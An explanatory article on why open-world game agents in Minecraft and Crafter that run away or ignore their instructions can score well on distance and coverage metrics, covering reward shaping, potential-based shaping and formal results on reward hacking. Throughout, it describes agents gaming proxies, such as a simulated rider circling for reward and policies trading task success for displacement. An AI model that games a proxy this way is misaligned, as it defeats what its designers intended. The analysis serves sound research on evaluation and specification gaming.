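# Why open-world agents that run away or ignore their goals can score well on exploration metrics

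## Open-world agents, exploration and exploitation

An open-world agent is a computer program that acts in a large environment, usually a video game, with many possible tasks and no single fixed objective. Researchers want such agents to follow instructions like "collect some wood" or "open that chest". A few lines of code can measure how far an agent travelled or how much of the map it saw, but checking whether it followed an instruction can be much harder. For a request like "build a haunted house", it is unclear what the code should detect. So evaluators often measure distance, area or novelty instead, and an agent that runs off in a straight line can then outscore one that follows its instruction.

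Much of this work uses Minecraft, a commercial game in which a player roams a three-dimensional world of blocks, digs up materials, crafts tools and builds things. The game generates its terrain by algorithm and, as Fan, Wang and colleagues noted in *MineDojo* (2022), has no specific reward to maximise and no storyline to follow. Hafner presented a much simpler game, Crafter, in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), and modelled it on Minecraft so that experiments would take only hours. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game on a grid of 64 × 64 cells, with a new map for every attempt. The agent gets one point the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements, such as finding water or collecting a diamond.

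### A player, a house and a chest

A small Minecraft task can introduce the vocabulary. It is one of 30 that *GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compiled to compare agents with one another and with people. The player starts in front of a villager's house and has to go in, open a chest and take the treasure. Each recorded attempt lasts 600 frames, or thirty seconds of play.

The *agent* is the program that controls the player. At every time step it receives the state of the game (in practice, usually just the picture on the screen) and picks an action, such as a step forward or a mouse click. Its *policy*, written π(a | s), is the rule that gives the probability of picking action a in state s. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish.

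A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each step. A *task reward* comes from the environment and marks progress on the task. Here it might be 1 when the treasure enters the player's inventory and 0 at every other step. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. This total is usually discounted, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a factor γ just below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, taking the treasure on the last of 600 frames adds only about 0.002 to the discounted total.

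The policy π(a | s) has no input for a goal such as opening the chest. A *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), also takes a goal g, so it can respond to the same view of a house with one action for "open the chest" and another for "collect wood". The goal can be a sentence or a picture. GROOT, the agent that Cai and colleagues built, receives it as a video clip of somebody doing the task. Some well-known Minecraft agents have no goal input. VPT, which learned to play by imitating YouTube videos, takes no instructions, so it cannot distinguish the chest task from any other.

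An agent that takes a goal as input may still ignore it. If training leaves π(a | s, g) nearly the same for every g, the agent behaves as if it had no instruction. Its *default behaviour* is what it does in that case.

### Exploration and exploitation

*Exploration* is acting to find out what the environment contains or what actions do, while giving up some immediate reward. *Exploitation* is using what the agent has already learned to complete the task.

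Take a player with two levers. Lever A pays 5 every time, and the player knows it. Nobody has tried lever B. There is a one-in-four chance that it pays 10 every time, and otherwise it always pays 0. On a single pull B is a bad bet, worth 2.5 on average against a certain 5. But suppose n pulls remain. A player who never touches B collects 5n. A player who tries B once, then stays with whichever lever turned out better, can expect

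¼ × 10n + ¾ × 5(n − 1) = 6.25n − 3.75.

The two plans tie at three pulls. At ten, the player who looked can expect 58.75 and the one who didn't gets 50. Looking gives up the same expected reward in both cases, but a player with ten pulls has more of them left in which to use the answer.

The example also shows when exploration should stop. Once B has paid 0, pulling it again teaches the player nothing and gives up another 5. Real payoffs are noisy, so one pull is rarely enough, and the player has to judge how many are. For problems about as simple as the levers, where an action has no effect on the situation that follows, mathematicians have algorithms that provably balance exploration and exploitation. Chen, Hong and colleagues point out in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) that no such algorithm is known for the general case, and practitioners use rules of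 thumb such as taking a random action now and then.

Pure exploitation can be a worse way to get reward than a mix of exploration and exploitation. In the simulations in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026), agents had to find their way to a reward, and those with an intermediate mix reached it most efficiently. As agents became more reward-driven, they learned less about which place leads to which, so they had a worse map for reaching the reward.

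### What an open world changes

In a bandit problem, every pull of a lever gives a reward. In an open world most actions give none, and an untrained agent may never stumble on a sequence that does. Fan and colleagues trained Minecraft agents on several short tasks in two ways, once with a hand-written reward that gave credit for progress and once with a reward for success alone. With the hand-written reward, the agents milked a cow in 62.8% of trials and sheared a sheep in 52.3%. With the success-only reward, both figures were zero, though the agents succeeded at fighting a spider in 47.8% of trials. Hand-written rewards take a lot of effort to design, and Fan and colleagues supply them for only a small part of their task list.

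The second change is that the map has no practical edge. An agent soon explores two levers, and even Crafter's grid has only 4,096 cells, fewer than the 10,000 steps an episode there can last. A Minecraft player can run in one direction for a whole episode and still find new ground, so only the task could bring exploration to an end.

An open-world agent's instructions may leave out much of what it needs to do. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses Minecraft instructions that deliberately omit necessary steps, such as preparing a tool before mining a block that requires it. The agent has to work out the missing steps from its surroundings. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the paper's main comparison, completed 77.7% of single-step tasks and 23.9% of those with hidden prerequisites. Some of what looks like wandering is therefore needed to complete the task, so an evaluator cannot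 simply penalise every detour.

### Three failures that look alike

If the thirty seconds run out with the chest still shut and the player on the grass some way from the house, at least three different things could have gone wrong.

The agent may have explored too much. It can already open doors and chests, and it would have the treasure by now if it had gone straight in, but it keeps searching the village for things it has not yet seen. Chen and colleagues describe this pattern in Atari games, where they trained agents on the game score plus a curiosity reward, a bonus that the agent computes for itself when it reaches unfamiliar states. The bonus helped where points were scarce but caused needless exploration where points were easy to find, and in games such as *James Bond*, agents trained with it scored lower than agents trained on the game score alone.

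Too little exploration can leave the player in the same field. Suppose the agent found a small reward among the trees beyond the house early in training, and now heads for the trees every time and never tries the door. Language models used as agents are prone to this kind of early commitment. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) tested them on a task similar to the two levers, in which an agent handed a job to one of two partners in each of 50 rounds, and one partner was better than the other. Across 30 runs, most agents picked the better partner either nearly always or nearly never. They had settled on a partner within the first few rounds, sometimes the worse one, and did not reconsider.

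*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks designed to trap those that settle for early rewards. In one task, the rewards are hidden in a tree where some branches start high and then level off, while others start low and climb. With 36 queries, GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, found rewards averaging 58% of the best available. A rule a few lines long, which picks the next node at random but favours those whose parent had a higher reward, reached 94%. Splitting the same budget among several independent runs and keeping the best result helped the models. The paper proves that splitting cannot beat an optimal single run on these tasks, so the improvement is good evidence that the single runs were getting stuck. However, the tasks are abstract puzzles, and it is an open question how far the result applies to an agent moving through a game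 world.

The remaining possibility is that the agent ignored the goal and ran across the grass because its policy does that by default. This is not really exploration, because an exploring agent uses what it finds. After searching one house, for example, it goes on to another or comes back for the chest it saw. An agent that runs by default may steer around a pond, but it is not seeking information, and it would still pass the same house in the same way after a hundred attempts.

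| Failure | What it looks like in the chest task | Metrics that reward it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring too much | Could open the chest, but goes on visiting new places until time runs out | Coverage (the share of the map, rooms or objects visited), counts of new things seen, distance |
| Exploring too little | Returns to a small reward it found early and never tries the door | Few steps taken, quick or steady reward |
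| Ignoring the goal | Runs off in much the same way whatever the instruction | Distance travelled, displacement (straight-line distance from the start), often coverage too |

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) gives some support to the entry about few steps. It found that agents often fail to uncover the details of their environment, and it attributes this to the usual practice of optimising them to finish in as few interactions as possible.

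Identifying the failure matters because the remedies conflict. An agent that settles too early needs more incentive to explore. The same incentive may well raise the distance score of an agent that ignores its goal without getting it to open the chest. Weakening a curiosity reward will not help if the agent ran away for some other reason. Real agents can also combine the three failures, and a single thirty-second recording is often not enough to tell them apart.

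### The intended task and the proxy metric

The *intended task* is what the designer or user wants done. A *proxy metric* is a measurable stand-in for it. For example, a player might walk 12 blocks, go in and take the treasure in one attempt at the chest task, and run 150 blocks across the plain in another. The second attempt scores far higher on displacement.

Cai and colleagues avoided this by giving their human judges a separate scale for each task. The scale for the chest task starts at "Ignore the house and run away", then rises through opening the door, entering the house and opening the chest to taking the treasure. For another task in the same set, "run and explore", the only criterion is to get as far as possible, so the same thirty seconds of running would be the worst possible result on the first task and an excellent one on the second. Running off, or "just run", is also the lowest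 grade for at least nine other tasks in the set, including collecting wood, climbing a mountain and shooting a bow, presumably because the people who wrote the scales had watched agents do it.

Researchers use proxies partly because Minecraft offers no better measure. Fan and colleagues divide their Minecraft tasks into 1,581 that code can check from the state of the game, such as whether the player holds a gold pickaxe, and 1,560 creative ones with no easily automated success criterion. *MCU* (2023) reports that even human players could not complete many of the creative tasks, and that only the tasks with a clear reward signal could be run as tests. Hafner, writing in 2021, thought it unclear which metric researchers should use to evaluate a Minecraft agent.

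Researchers also use exploration metrics because task success can be expensive to measure. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested an instruction-following agent across a range of games and needed three ways of judging success. In research environments, code could read the true state of the game. Commercial games generally hide that state, so the team wrote programs to detect on-screen text that indicated success, which works only for tasks that produce such text. For the remaining tasks, people watched videos of the agent, with five raters per video because raters disagree. Human judgement covered a broader variety of tasks than either automatic method, but cost more. The player's coordinates are easy to log where the game exposes them, and they can be used to score any agent, including those like VPT that take no instructions and so can't be scored on following them.

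Distance and coverage arguably also measure something useful. When rewards are rare, an agent that never leaves its starting point will not find them. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) places agents in an environment for up to 100 steps with no task and scores them on the share of predefined places, key objects and critical states they discover. In that setting, coverage is close to what the evaluator wants to measure. Once the agent has an instruction, coverage is only a proxy for success, and so are more meaningful counts such as achievements. A Crafter agent that is asked for a diamond but instead drinks from a lake and sleeps safely through the night has unlocked two achievements without completing its task.

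## How distance and coverage are measured, and what happens when they are rewarded

Minecraft gives a player's position as three numbers, with x and z for the location on the map and y for the height. Every distance or coverage score is computed from the list of positions p₀, p₁, …, p_T that an agent passes through in an episode. Researchers reduce this list to a single number in several ways, and the choice of method can determine which agent scores highest.

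### Distance

*Path length* is the sum of all the steps:

L = |p₁ − p₀| + |p₂ − p₁| + … + |p_T − p_(T−1)|.

*ODYSSEY* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used total distance travelled to compare language-model agents roaming Minecraft without a specific goal. The total includes walking, sprinting, climbing, swimming and every other way of moving, so an agent that paces back and forth in front of its starting point can also travel a long distance. The paper treats distance as a supplementary figure and judges exploration mainly by how many different items an agent obtains.

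*Maximum displacement* takes care of the pacing. It is the farthest the agent ever gets from where it started, measured on the flat map:

D = the largest value over the episode of √((x_t − x₀)² + (z_t − z₀)²).

*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) calls D "travel distance" and takes the measure from the work on VPT. Its agent, also named STEVE-1, is a version of VPT that accepts instructions. Because D is a maximum, an agent that walks out and comes home again keeps its full score. D also leaves out height (y), so an agent that digs fifty blocks straight down to look for diamonds scores zero. Besides distance, the paper records the largest number of logs, seeds and dirt blocks that the agent held at any point.

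A third option is to draw the smallest circle that encloses the trajectory, seen from above. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, drew such circles on a map of where their agent had been. The agent, Voyager, used GPT-4 to propose its own tasks and to write the code that controlled the player. They reported that it travelled 2.3 times as far as the agents they compared it with, over three runs per method. They plotted each trajectory from the places where the agent stopped to query GPT-4, so the map leaves out any detour between two queries. Where they give the ratio, they do not specify whether it compares path lengths or circle widths. This affects how impressive the number is, because a circle 2.3 times as wide has 5.3 times the area.

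The result is now dated, since GPT-4 is several generations old and two of the three rival methods never made a wooden tool in any run. Distance was also a fairer measure there than it would be for the chest task, because all the rival agents were instructed to "explore the world and get as many items as possible". Even so, Wang and colleagues' logs show that wider travel did not always bring more success. In its second run AutoGPT, one of the rivals, stayed in one type of terrain, a snowy forest, and collected 22 kinds of item, including an iron pickaxe. In its third run ReAct, another rival, collected only two kinds of item, including dirt, while crossing four types of terrain.

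### Coverage

*Coverage* divides the map into cells and counts how many the agent reached:

coverage = (cells visited or seen) ÷ (cells in the region).

Researchers measure coverage as a share of a limited region because a full Minecraft world is about 60 million blocks on a side, and any agent's share of that would be effectively zero.

Park, Cho and Ahn (2024), in *MrSteve*, put agents on a map of 100 × 100 blocks enclosed by high walls and gave them 6,000 steps, or five minutes of play. They divided the map into cells roughly ten blocks wide and recorded the share of cells that the agent's path crossed. They also recorded the average number of times an agent returned to the same cell, called the revisit count. A good explorer should have a low count. Their agent, MrSteve, which adds a memory of places and events to STEVE-1, covered 84% of the cells with a revisit count of 0.38. STEVE-1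 on its own, with the instruction "Go Explore", covered 51% with a revisit count of 2.68.

Coverage depends on how well an agent moves as well as where it chooses to go. MrSteve picks the least-visited cell as its next destination, and a separate program, the navigator, steers the player there. When Park and colleagues kept the rule for picking destinations but swapped in a weaker navigator, which struggled with mountains and rivers, coverage fell from 84% to 32%. An agent can therefore score low because it navigates poorly, even if it chooses its destinations well.

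*WISE* (Cheng and Chen, 2026) counts a cell as covered if the agent visited it or had it in view. The paper uses two fixed regions, of 128 × 128 and 384 × 384 blocks. After 10,000 steps in the smaller region, its agent, also called WISE, had covered 97%, MrSteve 67%, and STEVE-1, again with "Go Explore", 19%.

Park and colleagues found 84% coverage for MrSteve and 51% for STEVE-1. Cheng and Chen got much lower figures for the same two agents, even though they gave them more time and used a looser rule for what counts as covered. Their region is 64% larger, which explains part of the gap. Cell size probably explains some of the rest, because an agent covers a whole ten-block cell by taking a single step into it. Coverage percentages from different papers can't be compared. Region size also affects comparisons within a paper. WISE covered 83% of Cheng and Chen's larger map in 40,000 steps,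 compared with 97% of the smaller one, but that 83% is nearly eight times as much ground.

### Three agents and one chest

Put three agents at the corner of a field of 20 × 20 blocks that contains the house and the chest.

- A runs 160 blocks in a straight line along one side of the field and leaves it after the first 20.
- B searches the field in eight parallel passes of 20 blocks each. It goes past the house and never opens the chest.
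- C walks 15 blocks to the house and opens the chest.

Suppose each agent covers a strip 2.5 blocks wide as it moves, so one pass across the field covers an eighth of it.

| Measure | A (runs away) | B (searches) | C (opens the chest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length, in blocks | 160 | 160 | 15 |
| Maximum displacement, in blocks | 160 | at most 28 | 15 |
| Smallest enclosing circle, in square blocks | 20,100 | 630 | 180 |
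| New ground covered anywhere, in square blocks | 400 | 400 | 38 |
| Share of the field covered | 13% | 100% | 9% |
| Chest opened | no | no | yes |

Each circle's area is calculated from its diameter. A's diameter is the full length of its run, 160 blocks, so its area is π × 80² ≈ 20,100 square blocks. B's farthest two points are opposite corners of the field, √(20² + 20²) ≈ 28 blocks apart, which gives about 630 square blocks. C's diameter of 15 blocks gives about 180. B's path length leaves out the short sidesteps between passes; including them would make its path slightly longer than A's.

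A and B covered exactly the same amount of ground, but A's circle is 32 times the size of B's, and A never saw 98% of what is inside its own circle. The enclosing circle, like displacement, measures how spread out a trajectory is, and a 160-block walk is most spread out when it follows a straight line.

Counting only the cells inside the field reverses the order of A and B. The boundary causes this, because without it the two tie at 400 cells. They would also tie, at 0.25% each, if the evaluator had drawn a region of 400 × 400 blocks that contained A's entire run. To get the reversal, the evaluator must already know which area matters, and that is knowledge about the task. A revisit count would not help, because none of the three goes over the same ground twice.

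C ranks last in every row of the table except the bottom one. Its movements are indistinguishable from those of an agent that walked 15 blocks and stood still, so the evaluator has to check the chest to rank C first.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

A poor distance measure makes evaluation results misleading. Rewarding distance during training also changes how the agent behaves, because the agent learns whatever movement earns the most reward.

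Designers reward distance and coverage because an untrained agent may never find a reward given only at the goal. Adding smaller rewards along the way is called *reward shaping*.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and reach a target 1,000 metres away (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). In their first experiments, they rewarded the rider for getting closer to the target but did not penalise it for moving away. The rider learned to ride in circles near its starting point.

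The rider can earn more reward by circling than by riding to the target. If a step from distance d to distance d′ earns d − d′ when that is positive and nothing otherwise, riding straight to a target 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 and ends the episode. If the rider instead circles its starting point at a radius of 30 metres, its distance from the target varies between 970 and 1,030 metres. Each lap earns 60 on the half that brings it closer and loses nothing on the other half. After 17 laps the rider has earned 1,020, more than the straight ride earns, and is no closer to the target than when it began.

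A lap is about 188 metres long, so circling earns roughly 0.32 in reward per metre, compared with 1 for riding straight. An agent that discounts future reward steeply would still ride straight, but one that looks far enough ahead would earn more by circling, because the circle never ends. Randløv and Alstrøm pointed out that circles of a certain size are very stable to ride, which presumably made them easy to find for a rider that still fell off often.

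### Why a potential cancels the loop

The obvious fix is to penalize retreat at the same rate that advance is rewarded. Each lap then gains 60 and loses 60, for a net reward of zero. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves a general version of this fix that applies to any environment and allows for discounting.

Their method starts with a *potential*, Φ(s), a number attached to each state s. The designer can choose it freely. For the bicycle, a natural choice is minus the distance to the target, so that Φ rises as the rider gets closer. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives, on top of the task reward,

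F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the usual discount factor. Written out over the first few steps, with each step discounted as usual, the payments are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second. The same happens with s₂ and with every state in between, however roundabout the route. After T steps only the two ends are left:

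total shaping = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Without discounting (γ = 1), a loop that ends where it began has s_T = s₀, so the total is exactly zero. With discounting, the loop leaves a small remainder, (γ^T − 1)Φ(s₀), which is slightly positive when Φ is minus a distance. This remainder gives the rider no reason to circle, because if the rider continues forever and Φ stays within bounds, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks towards zero and the lifetime total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the rider does. A rider that circles forever, one that goes to the target and one that never moves all receive the same total shaping reward from the same start. Any difference in their total reward comes from the task reward.

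The same cancellation applies to single decisions. In state s, shaping lowers the long-run value of every available action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change. Shaping does change how soon a learner finds that action. In effect, the learner starts with Φ as a first guess at how good each state is.

One of the theorem's conditions is that the potential must be zero when an episode ends, which matters a good deal for games with a time limit. Suppose a designer takes Φ to be displacement from the start, ignores discounting, and stops the episode after 600 frames without resetting Φ. The intermediate terms still cancel, so the total is the agent's displacement at the final frame. A collects 160 and C collects 15. Penalizing retreat has removed the reward for circling, but running away is still rewarded. To restore the guarantee, the designer has to set the final potential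 to zero, so that the last step subtracts everything the agent gained by being far from the start.

The theorem also guarantees only that shaping preserves which behaviours are optimal under the task reward the designer already has. If no code can detect the open chest and the task reward is zero everywhere, every behaviour is optimal both before and after shaping.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the added reward is not a difference of potentials, it changes which behaviour is best for at least one combination of environment and task reward. Such a reward can still be harmless in a particular task, but a designer who knows nothing more about the environment has no guarantee that it will be. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping failures to such rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the result and characterised all the changes to a reward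 that leave the set of optimal policies unchanged.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid robot, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards that lack the guarantee. An engineer who can watch the robot and adjust the reward when it misbehaves may not need the guarantee.

### Paying for coverage in Minecraft

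An agent can't keep earning a reward for entering new cells by circling, as the bicycle did, because a second lap enters no new cells. But new ground never runs out in Minecraft, so an agent rewarded only for entering new cells has no reason to stop at the house.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks*, used such a reward successfully by limiting it to a skill for finding things. They noticed that reinforcement learning could teach an agent to harvest wood or milk if the tree or cow was nearby at the start, but did much worse otherwise. So they trained a separate finding skill with two layers. The upper layer picks a place to go and earns reward according to how many squares of 10 × 10 blocks the agent reaches. The lower layer walks there and earns reward for the change in its distance from that place. During a task,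 the agent explores this way only until its sensors detect the target. It then walks to the target, and another skill takes over.

The finding skill raised the agent's completion rate from 19% to 42% on tasks based on cutting trees, from 10% to 29% on tasks based on mining stone, and from 17% to 32% on tasks with animals. The rate hardly changed on tasks based on mining ore, at 24% without the skill and 27% with it. The coverage reward could do this without producing a runaway agent because the sensors, rather than the reward, determined when the search was over.

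Training on coverage did not guarantee high coverage. When Park and colleagues ran this same explorer on their walled map, it reached 16% of the cells and went back to each about six times on average. They attributed this to the upper layer losing track of where it had been as the path grew longer, and the lower layer getting stuck in rough terrain. The reward matched what Yuan and colleagues wanted from the finding skill quite well, but the agent was not very good at earning it.

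### Creatures that fell over

The bicycle agent exploited a reward that ignored half of each lap. A distance reward can also mislead when it is symmetrical, if the agent finds a way of moving that the designer didn't anticipate. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected dozens of such cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. One comes from the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims, who bred virtual creatures in a physics simulation in the early 1990s. Each creature had a body of connected blocks, with a small network driving its joints. In each generation, Sims's program kept the creatures that moved best across the ground and bred new ones from them with random changes.

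Sims's creatures at first evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, although he had hoped for legs or at least wriggling. Falling gave them a lot of speed without requiring coordination, and some of the creatures added a somersault to get a little farther.

Height helped so much because a taller creature can move farther just by falling over, without using its muscles. When a rigid pole of height h topples, its centre moves sideways by h/2, so doubling the height doubles the distance. A short test makes the problem worse because a toppling creature covers all its distance in the first moments, before a clumsy walker has got going.

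Potential-based shaping would not have helped Sims, because his creatures were not exploiting a reward loop, and distance was the whole objective, so there was no separate task reward to protect. He instead changed the test by letting each creature collapse and settle before measurement began, so that energy stored in its starting pose no longer counted. This worked because he had watched the creatures and knew which trick to block.

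### When a proxy cannot be gamed

It would be useful to know in advance which proxies are open to this kind of trick. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a strict definition. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under the intended reward, and let J̃(π) be its expected total under the proxy. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

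J̃(π′) > J̃(π) but J(π′) < J(π).

In other words, moving from π to π′ improves the proxy score but makes the actual outcome worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*. Displacement fails as a proxy for opening the chest because switching from C to A raises it from 15 to 160 but leaves the chest shut.

Their main theorem says that if the agent can choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same total. A nontrivial proxy that is even slightly coarser than the intended reward can therefore be hacked.

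A small example shows where the room for error comes from. Suppose an attempt at the chest task can end in three ways, with these values:

| Outcome | Intended reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the chest | 1 | 1 |
| Enters the house but leaves the chest shut | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Stays outside | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the outcomes correctly but scores the middle one too high. If each policy always leads to the same outcome, any improvement on the proxy is also an improvement on the intended reward. This can fail when a policy's outcome varies between attempts. For example, one policy opens the chest in 80% of attempts and stays outside in the rest, so it scores 0.8 on both the proxy and the intended reward. Another always enters the house but never opens the chest, so it scores 0.9 on the proxy and 0.5 on the intended reward. An agent trained on the proxy will switch from the first policy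 to the second.

The general proof uses the same idea. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state. The proxy total and the intended total are therefore both linear in these frequencies, and each rises fastest in one direction in the space of frequencies. If the two directions are exactly opposite, the proxy is plainly hackable. If they differ in any other way, a third direction raises the proxy total and lowers the intended one, and a policy that can be adjusted slightly in any direction can move that way.

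Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent chooses from a finite list of policies that differ in what they do, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the intended reward. The three fixed outcomes above are an example. But a neural network's behaviour shifts a little with each training update, so a finite list describes it badly.

Potential-based shaping passes the strict test because it changes every policy's expected total reward by the same constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Almost nothing else that a designer would call a proxy passes this test.

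The theorem assumes a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. A proxy counts as hackable if a single bad pair of policies exists, even if training would never come near either of them and the loss would be tiny. Since practically every proxy is hackable by this definition, the definition can't distinguish a sensible proxy from a useless one.

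### Proxies that work only for ordinary behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that people adopt a proxy because it tracks the goal in the behaviour they have seen so far. They fix a *reference policy*, for example an agent that imitates human players, and ask how strongly the proxy and the intended reward correlate over the situations and actions that this policy produces. They count the proxy as reasonable if the correlation r is above zero. They define *reward hacking* as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less of the intended reward than the reference policy had.

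The chest task can show how this happens if we simplify each attempt to a single choice among three behaviours. Suppose that in ordinary play 49% of attempts never leave the starting point, 50% walk 15 blocks and open the chest, and 1% run 160 blocks away. Most attempts that leave the starting point reach the chest, so displacement and success have a correlation of about 0.35. Someone looking at these recordings could reasonably conclude that displacement is a rough sign of success.

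| | Stays put | Opens the chest | Runs away | Mean displacement | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 49% | 50% | 1% | 9 | 50% |
| Moderate optimisation | 0% | 82% | 18% | 41 | 82% |
| Full optimisation | 0% | 0% | 100% | 160 | 0% |

The middle row is the policy that gains the most displacement for a limited departure from ordinary play. Optimising displacement helps at first because it gets the agent off the starting point, and most of the attempts that start moving go to the chest. By the time no attempts stand still, success has risen from 50% to 82%, so a designer who checked progress halfway would see only improvement. After that, displacement can rise only if attempts that would have opened the chest run away instead, and success falls to zero.

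Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the damage. Let P be the gain in the proxy and G the gain in the intended reward, each measured in standard deviations of ordinary behaviour. Let χ² (chi-squared) measure how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. To compute it, square each new frequency, divide by the old one, add up the results and subtract 1. Then

G ≥ (P − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

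The proxy can be split into a part that moves with the intended reward and a remainder unrelated to it, and an agent can raise its proxy score through either. The square root is the most that the remainder can contribute once behaviour has shifted by χ², so any gain beyond it must reflect a real gain in the intended reward.

In the middle row of the table, P is 1.86 and χ² is 3.45, and the formula guarantees a success rate of at least 67%, compared with an actual rate of 82%. In the last row, P is 8.93, but χ² rises to 99 because running away was so rare in ordinary play. The formula then gives no guarantee, because it allows success to drop by as much as 57 percentage points from a starting rate of 50%.

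To use the limit, a designer must know r, which requires at least some measurements of the intended reward. The new policy must also do only things the reference policy sometimes does. If no player in the recordings ever ran for a whole episode, χ² is infinite for an agent that does, and the formula gives no useful limit. This is likely to be the case for runaway agents, since few Minecraft players run forward for a whole episode.

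The limit depends on how often the agent is in each situation, not only on how it acts there. Designers often try to keep an agent close to human play by penalising changes in its action probabilities at each step, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue for penalising changes in where the agent ends up. For a runner, a small change in action probabilities can greatly change where it ends up. A player with a 1% chance of turning aside at each frame runs straight through all 600 frames of an attempt about once in 400 tries. If that chance drops to zero, its action probabilities change by only one percentage point per frame, but it runs straight every time.

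## Agents that fall back on default behaviour and ignore the instruction

The chest task belongs to Minecraft SkillForge, the set of 30 tasks that Cai and colleagues published with GROOT. The tasks fall into six groups of five: collecting, exploring, crafting, using tools, surviving and building. In 18 of the 30 tasks, running is the lowest grade on the judges' scale. These 18 include all five survival tasks, such as fighting spiders and sleeping in a bed, but none of the crafting tasks. The crafting scales begin with a first step such as opening the inventory. An agent that runs away gains nothing when the scale omits running, because it still doesn't craft a ladder or build a gate.

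An agent that always ran in a straight line, regardless of the instruction, would do well only on "run and explore". An evaluator who tested it on that task alone would not notice that it was ignoring the instruction.

The judges used these scales to pick the better of two recordings of different players attempting the same task. Cai and colleagues turned 1,500 such choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Human players ranked first. GROOT ranked second, about 150 points ahead of STEVE-1, a lead that corresponds to winning about 70% of comparisons. Three versions of VPT, which takes no instructions, ranked last.

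### How imitation produces a habit

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, set out to train an agent on Minecraft videos from the internet. The videos show what happened on screen but not which keys the player pressed. So the team hired players, recorded nearly 2,000 hours of their play along with every key press and mouse movement, and trained a model to infer the action at each frame from the frames before and after it. This model got 90.6% of key presses right. The team used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and then trained VPT to predict each action from the frames so far. Training minimises

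−log π(a₁ | o₁) − log π(a₂ | o₁, o₂) − log π(a₃ | o₁, o₂, o₃) − …,

where o_t is the picture on the screen at step t and a_t is the action that the player took.

On average, this sum is smallest when the policy gives each action the same probability that human players do in the same situation. If 80% of the players who see a certain tree across a field run past it and 20% stop to chop it, the best policy runs past it 80% of the time. The formula doesn't include the player's goal, so VPT learns a mix of habits from people with different goals. Almost every goal involves moving around, and Lifshitz and colleagues describe VPT's default behaviour as running around and exploring.

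VPT also chops trees, hunts animals and sometimes takes items from village chests, so it would probably complete the chest task now and then without any instruction. It rarely does harder things. In an hour of play, it made 0.19 crafting tables on average, while the hired players made 5.44.

Researchers have good reason to keep this habit strong. Chopping one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, so an agent that attacked at random half the time would succeed once in 2⁶⁰ tries. When Baker and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train VPT to make a diamond pickaxe, they penalised it for moving too far from its imitation-trained behaviour. Without the penalty, it learned to obtain nothing beyond the four items it could already get. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds that human habits help where a reward is misleading, because people tend to take along a crafting table they will need later,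 even if leaving it behind would bring the next reward sooner.

### Why an instruction may not change the habit

Baker and colleagues also tried to make VPT follow instructions. About 17,000 hours of their video came with captions of the players' commentary, in which players sometimes said what they intended to do, such as chop trees. They cut this video into 30-second clips and continued training a version of VPT with each clip's caption as an extra input. Then they gave the agent sentences such as "I'm going to explore" and ran 1,000 five-minute episodes with each sentence.

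The agent travelled significantly farther when its instruction was about exploring or finding water. It also collected more wood, seeds or dirt when the instruction mentioned them. But Baker and colleagues couldn't get it to gather flowers or hunt, and saw no convincing sign that "I'm going to make a house" led to any building. When the agent had materials for a stone pickaxe and the instruction asked for a wooden one, it often made the stone one anyway, as most human players would. The team judged the control too weak to be practically useful.

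The instructions mostly worked for things that players often do anyway. Imitation makes this likely, because the policy learns to follow an instruction only as often as the recorded players did what it describes. Suppose that among players who have just talked about chopping wood, 40% stop at the tree in the field and 60% run past it, perhaps because they have a different tree in mind or are still talking. A policy that imitates these players perfectly will run past the tree 60% of the time when instructed to chop wood. An observer would conclude that it mostly ignores the instruction, even though it has learned its data correctly.

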